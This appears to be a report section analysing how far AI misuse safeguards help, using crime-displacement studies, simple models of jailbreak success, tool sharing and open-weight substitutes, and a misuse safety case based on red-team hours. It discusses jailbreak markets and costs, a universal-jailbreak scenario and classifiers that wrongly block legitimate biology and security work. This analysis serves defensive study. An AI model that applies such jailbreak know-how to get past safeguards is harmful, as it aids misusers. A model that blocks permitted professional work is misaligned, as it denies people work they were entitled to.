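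On a developer's service, the developer can still monitor users and ban them. Users can avoid this by running a model privately, but the largest models need expensive specialised servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the cost and expertise involved concentrate the risk from these models among well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and treats highly motivated users as the greater concern.

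Hardware is an obstacle for people working alone, but one person can rent servers and sell access to others, as the seller of Luciferus appears to do. The obstacle also shrinks with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. So a misuser who can't afford the server a model needs today may be able to run an equally capable model at home next year.

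### Web search and older tools

How much a person loses by going back to web search depends on the task. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with leading AI models as with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 10% of people with only the internet would succeed, their odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, or a success rate of 0.52/1.52, which is about 34%. In this example, a refusal that sent everyone back to web search would prevent about 70% of the successes. However, the participants were only writing a plan. Someone attempting real misuse could also try an open-weight model before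 going back to web search.

In routine hacking, by contrast, a beginner whom Claude refuses loses some convenience and patient tutoring, but can still run the ready-made scripts that beginners in Hughes and colleagues' study got more use out of.

### Whether blocked offenders move

Criminologists have long studied whether making a crime harder just moves it. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. They found this displacement in 26% of their observations and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond what the measure protected, in 27%. When displacement happened, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

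The 26% is the share of observations that showed signs of displacement, not the share of offenders who moved. Nearly half of the observations concerned moves to another place. Switching to a different AI model is more like a change of method. The review had only 49 observations of that kind, 11 of which showed displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police. The center also cautions that studies can miss offenders who move somewhere without data or switch to a crime that is hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

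Whether someone moves depends largely on their motivation, how well they know the alternatives, and how close those alternatives are. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. A career criminal is more likely to make the trip or learn a new method.

Distance and unfamiliarity hold people back much less online. People can open another chatbot in a new browser tab, and it works much like the first. Anyone can send the same request to five models in a few minutes, or split up a project so that only the refused parts go to a weaker model. So we should expect more displacement between AI models than between supermarkets, at least among people who know what they want.

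Studies of online crime mostly support this, though they also show casual users dropping out. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) followed Bitcoin payments through 24 unexpected closures of markets that sold drugs and other illegal goods. Total trade recovered within nine days on average. Users who moved to another market had traded a median of $3,883, compared with $387 for those who didn't, so losing the smaller traders barely affected the total.

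The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023 followed a similar pattern. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% less traffic. Vu and colleagues also found that 75% of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites went to only one of them. Yet the number of attacks soon recovered. Casual users may have given up while a smaller, committed group carried on attacking. This can't be confirmed from the visit records, which don't show who went to a booter that was still running.

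Moving elsewhere can be harder for sellers than for buyers. After police shut down the Hansa market, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream*, found that few of its vendors simply continued on another market. Many started again under a new identity and gave up the reputation they had built. Someone selling access to a jailbroken model also has a reputation to lose, unlike a person asking a chatbot for help.

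### Which misuse depends on the strongest models

When a hardened model refuses to write scam messages, run fake dating profiles or produce propaganda, people can switch to another model that does nearly as well, because models have been good enough for this work for years. Substitutes also exist for making forbidden images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Stronger safeguards on the leading hosted models would mostly deter people who were only mildly interested.

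People who are refused help with simple malware or attacks on known flaws can also turn to older tools and open-weight models. Kimi K3's one complete run suggests that such help now extends to attacks on small, poorly defended company networks, provided the attacker already has a way in.

Finding and exploiting new flaws in well-maintained software, or carrying a long attack through a defended network, still depends much more on the strongest closed models. Hardening those models should therefore prevent the most hacking in this kind of work. The estimates of the lag suggest that their lead lasts about half a year at any given level of ability, and GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show that people can already do parts of this work with other models.

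The loss from switching to an open-weight model is harder to estimate for biology than for hacking, and a novice planning a biological attack may lose a great deal or very little. AISI warns against applying its estimate for hacking to other subjects. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Other open-weight models did about as well. But the best models were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may have been too easy to separate them. The comparison also predates the closed models that Anthropic now thinks could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

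## How can the misuse prevented by a higher barrier be estimated?

Nobody can count the people who would have misused a model but gave up, because most of them leave no record. A simple model can still give a rough estimate. Let p be the share of would-be misusers who can get past the safeguards themselves, q the chance that each of the others finds a packaged tool that works, and d the chance that someone still blocked gets equivalent help elsewhere. The share who get help from the hardened model is

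a = p + (1 − p)q

and the share who get help from anywhere is

a + (1 − a)d

The table applies this to 1,000 would-be misusers, using hypothetical values.

| p | q | d | Get help from the hardened model | Get help from anywhere | Get no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 208 | 208 | 792 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 208 | 604 | 396 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20 | 69 | 931 |

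With no tools or substitutes, only the ten people who can break the model themselves get help. If a fifth of the others find a tool, that number rises to 208, even though the model is just as hard for an individual to break. If half of those still blocked can use a substitute, it rises to 604. When tools and substitutes are both rare, it falls to about 69.

The share of people the barrier stops is (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − d). In the third row, it stops 396 people. Making the model ten times harder to break alone would lower p to 0.001 but stop only about four more people. Halving q instead would stop about 50 more, and halving d would stop 198 more. A developer has little control over d, but hardening can lower q as well as p because it makes tools harder to build and shortens the time they work. Once few people can break the model unaided, most of the benefit of further hardening has to come from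 lowering q.

These figures compare the hardened model with one that helps everybody. The benefit of a single upgrade is smaller. Suppose that under the old safeguards p was 0.3, q was 0.6 and d was 0.5. The old safeguards would have stopped 140 people and the new ones stop 396, so the upgrade prevented 256 people from getting help.

### When the chances are not independent

Researchers would have to estimate these numbers from different groups, for example p from red-teaming, q from test purchases and d from comparisons between models. Combining these averages assumes that they are independent, so that someone who fails to find a tool is as likely as anyone else to find another model. That is unlikely, because a determined person will search harder for both.

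Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are committed and 800 are casual. Each committed person has an 80% chance of finding a tool and a 90% chance of finding a substitute if still blocked. For casual people, the chances are 5% and 40%. The averages across all 1,000 are still 20% and 50%, but about 545 people get help instead of the 604 the simple model predicts. The barrier stops about 451 of the 800 casual people and only four of the 200 committed ones. If the committed people do most of the damage, counting the people stopped greatly overstates how much damage the barrier prevents.

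A working tool can also reach everyone at once. A q of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of people find a tool every year, or that a tool everybody can find appears one year in five. In both cases, the hardened model helps an average of 208 people a year. But in the second case, it helps ten people in each of four years and all 1,000 in the fifth. A fast patch in the fifth year would therefore prevent most of the misuse.

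### From getting help to doing harm

The effect of a barrier also depends on how much AI help raises people's chance of success. In the earlier example based on UK AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols, AI multiplied novices' odds by 4.7, raising their success rate from 10% to about 34%. Among 1,000 people, that means 100 feasible protocols if nobody gets AI help and about 343 if everybody does. If the weaker barrier lets 604 people get help, they produce about 247 in total, and if the stronger one lets 69 get help, they produce about 117. Of the 243 extra protocols that AI would otherwise add, the weaker barrier therefore prevents about 96 and the stronger one about 226.

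Across the study's confidence interval, the number of extra protocols would range from 137 to 367. The estimate depends just as much on the 10% starting rate, which is hypothetical. If only one novice in 1,000 would succeed without AI, about five in 1,000 would succeed with it.

A feasible protocol is still a long way from a virus. UK AISI scores protocols out of ten and treats any protocol that scores below five as missing something essential. It tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scoring. It reports that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This comparison doesn't show how much the model helped, because the more diligent participants may have used it more.

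### From red-team hours to annual risk

A developer can estimate risk in more detail with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse, one based on the model lacking a dangerous ability and the other on safeguards that keep people from using such an ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer.

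One method measures how much time safeguards add to a harmful project. Experts write a set of requests representing what someone would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each person has completed after each hour of work. A grader scores the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model's.

Banning the red-teamers would make this test slow and erratic, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

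The next step converts the extra time into risk. If a novice would make Q requests a day, and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days in total, then

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q days

Suppose 100 answers would give a novice a 10% chance of success. At two requests a day, the project takes 50 days with an unprotected model. If safeguards add 100 days, the novice needs 150 days to reach the same 10% chance. Under these assumptions, safeguards prevent harm when the novice gives up before finishing.

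The annual risk is

N × D × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt

where N is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, P(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. To simplify the example, suppose that anyone who stops early has no chance of success. Of 20 people a year who try, 40% would last 50 days and 10% would last 150. The unprotected model then leads to 0.8 successes a year and the protected one to 0.2.

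Clymer and colleagues then subtract the risk that would exist without the assistant. If novices would succeed 0.1 times a year anyway, the assistant adds 0.7 successes a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. The paper's formula for this baseline seems to contain a slip, because it uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant instead of the curve for no assistant, which would match the paper's definitions.

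That baseline should include substitutes for the hardened model. As open-weight models improve, the baseline rises and the hardened model adds less risk, so its developer can more easily argue that releasing it is safe, even though the public is no safer.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make each of them err on the side of caution:

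- Success takes at least two weeks of work.
- A fixed number of attempts happen each year, spread evenly.
- The attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards don't change which requests people make or their order.
- People need a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. That limit is more than twice FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,200 on the cost of finding a jailbreak of Fable 5 by random search. So a novice by this definition might be able to buy a good deal of skill if someone were selling it.

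### What the safety case assumes about sharing

Clymer and colleagues recognise that people who mean no harm may find a jailbreak and share it with people who do. They have the developer monitor for this after release rather than estimate a fixed chance of it, like q. The developer keeps paying red-teamers, who search social media and black markets for jailbreaks with the same resources as a novice. The developer also buys jailbreaks when the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed an agreed threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

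In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With the example values used, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed a long time to complete their projects. A response within one month would therefore be fast enough.

But the month starts only when the developer notices the problem. If a private service operated for ten weeks before the red team found it, a fix a month later would come after the three months had ended. Someone who sells only to people they know could stay hidden that long.

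The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when. This is doubtful for a packaged tool, because an easy tool can prompt new people to attempt misuse as well as help those who already intended to. Few of the people who signed up to the booter IPStresser, for example, would have built their own network of hijacked computers. The model with 1,000 people has the same weakness, because it fixes that number in advance.

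The method works best for slow projects. Clymer and colleagues say that a case like theirs is difficult to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. These limits exclude much hacking. They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that excessive caution could burden developers with false alarms. Anthropic made an argument of this kind for a real model in its 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections, and warned that the safeguards' effectiveness may shift as attackers and defenders adapt.

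### Fraud and biological weapons

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers both scams and biological misuse, but a barrier that works against one may do little against the other. Scammers are numerous and have good substitutes. If p is 0.01, q is 0.2 and d is 0.95, hardening stops only about 40 of every 1,000 scammers. This still helps, because each scammer who gives up means fewer victims. Many scammers also need no jailbreak, so the barrier doesn't affect them.

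For biological weapons, a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose 20 people make a serious attempt, each with a 1% chance of success if a model helps and 0.1% if it doesn't.

| Share who get help | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 18% |
| 60.4% | 12% |
| 6.9% | 3% |
| Nobody | 2% |

The strong barrier removes most of the added risk. But if one of the 20 is a trained scientist who is far more likely to succeed than the others, stopping that person may matter more than stopping the other 19.

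Packaged tools are probably rarer for biology, because there are few customers and each has to trust a stranger who could be an informant. But a hobbyist who breaks a model for fun and posts the method online doesn't need customers. Secrecy also makes q hard to measure. A fraud tool with thousands of users will probably leak, while a private sale to one person may leave no trace. Failing to find biological jailbreaks for sale is therefore weaker evidence that none exist than failing to find fraud tools would be.

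Researchers can compare fraud before and after a change in safeguards, much as they counted booter attacks around the police seizures. This doesn't work for AI-assisted biological attacks, because researchers would learn almost nothing from a count of zero before and after. Even suspicious activity is hard to classify. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned accounts linked to the biology cases but withheld the researchers' names, partly because it was unsure of their aims. Estimates for catastrophic misuse therefore have to rely mostly on expert judgement.

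### The value of delay

The calculations so far keep d fixed, but d rises as other models catch up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that training the best model costs more each year, while reaching any given level of ability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. In that world, controls would have to become more invasive until the authorities were watching anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

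Toner therefore argues that the realistic aim is to make good use of the adaptation buffer, the head start that defenders have before a dangerous ability spreads, rather than to keep such abilities from misusers forever. Society can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying their spread, which safeguards help to do.

Toner suggests that during the buffer, governments could help power and water companies prepare for AI-assisted hacking, and companies could build new defensive abilities into common software before attackers have them. Toner's examples for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner isn't an expert in either field and presents these as illustrations.

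One objection is that delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare. Suppose a new ability causes 10 units of harm a month until defenders have spent six months preparing, and 4 a month after that. Suppose also that safeguards delay its spread to misusers by six months.

| Situation | Harm over two years |
|---|---|
| No delay, and defenders start preparing when attacks begin | 132 |
| Six-month delay, but defenders wait for the attacks | 108 |
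| Six-month delay, and defenders prepare during it | 72 |

In this example, delay alone prevents 24 units of harm, while delay with preparation prevents 60. Postponing attacks therefore has some value in itself, so the objection is slightly too strong, but most of the benefit depends on the preparation.

The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could secure their software. The programme uncovered many vulnerabilities, but finding a flaw reduces risk only once it has been fixed and users have installed the fix. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It now offers open-source projects free security scans and is sending engineers to help protect infrastructure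 such as power grids and water systems.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving a specialised model to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Developing new vaccines and building factories takes much longer than patching software, so a six-month buffer may be too short. Toner acknowledges that the time may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent serious attacks.

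A barrier does not delay misuse that people can already carry out well by other means, such as writing scam emails. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call for society to adapt as well as limit what AI can do. A related post, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, applies the idea to targeted scam emails written by AI. Besides limiting the spread of the ability, society could discourage its harmful use by prosecuting senders, defend against the initial harm by filtering the emails, or repair the damage by helping victims recover their money.

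### Identity checks and restricted release

A developer can also restrict an ability to people it has vetted, which makes a misuser's skill with jailbreaks matter much less. Let v be the share of misusers who pass the vetting or get into an approved account, and d the share of the rest who get help elsewhere. The share who get help from any source is then v + (1 − v)d. If v is 0.02 and d is 0.05, about 69 misusers in 1,000 get help, as in the best case with tools and substitutes, no matter how many are good at jailbreaking. But if d is 0.5, 510 get help, because vetting can't stop people from using a different model.

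The formula also assumes that nobody can get the restricted ability by jailbreaking a public model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a good enough jailbreak of Fable could unlock much of what Mythos offers to vetted users. Identity checks therefore replace the skill barrier only if the public model lacks the ability altogether.

OpenAI began vetting users for cybersecurity work in February 2026, acknowledging in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions had created friction for people acting in good faith. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI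 released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

Someone who steals a vetted account also gets its privileges. Since September, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, or return to ordinary access. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey makes a login harder to take over, but it may not protect the API keys that attackers stole in several of Anthropic's cases.

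Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, but *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three levels of access with fewer blocks for qualifying professionals. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), specialists accept closer monitoring of their activity in return for models without the usual filters. This monitoring could be a serious drawback for a security company whose clients expect confidentiality.

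Classifiers can unexpectedly block honest users who haven't yet been vetted. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German IT blogger van de Meer (2026) describes a coding session in which a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and an older model took over. The classifiers also check files and web search results that the model reads, so material the user didn't write can trigger them. Van de Meer applied for verification and got access.

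Safeguards have hindered biologists more. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Fable 5's launch in June drew a backlash from AI researchers because biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions were rerouted to an older model. In August, even after unblocking many everyday health questions, Anthropic said that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. Legitimate medical work can require dangerous material. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argued that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

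False alarms are hard to avoid when misusers are rare. Suppose a million people ask biology questions and ten of them want a weapon. A classifier that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would block about 10,000 honest people, or roughly 1,100 for each misuser it stops. That could be worthwhile if one misuser might start a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for petty fraud. Verification can reduce the number of honest people blocked by letting specialists through, if they can get verified. In late August, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme with the US government to give life scientists its strongest models. Other biologists and chemists still had to use weaker ones.
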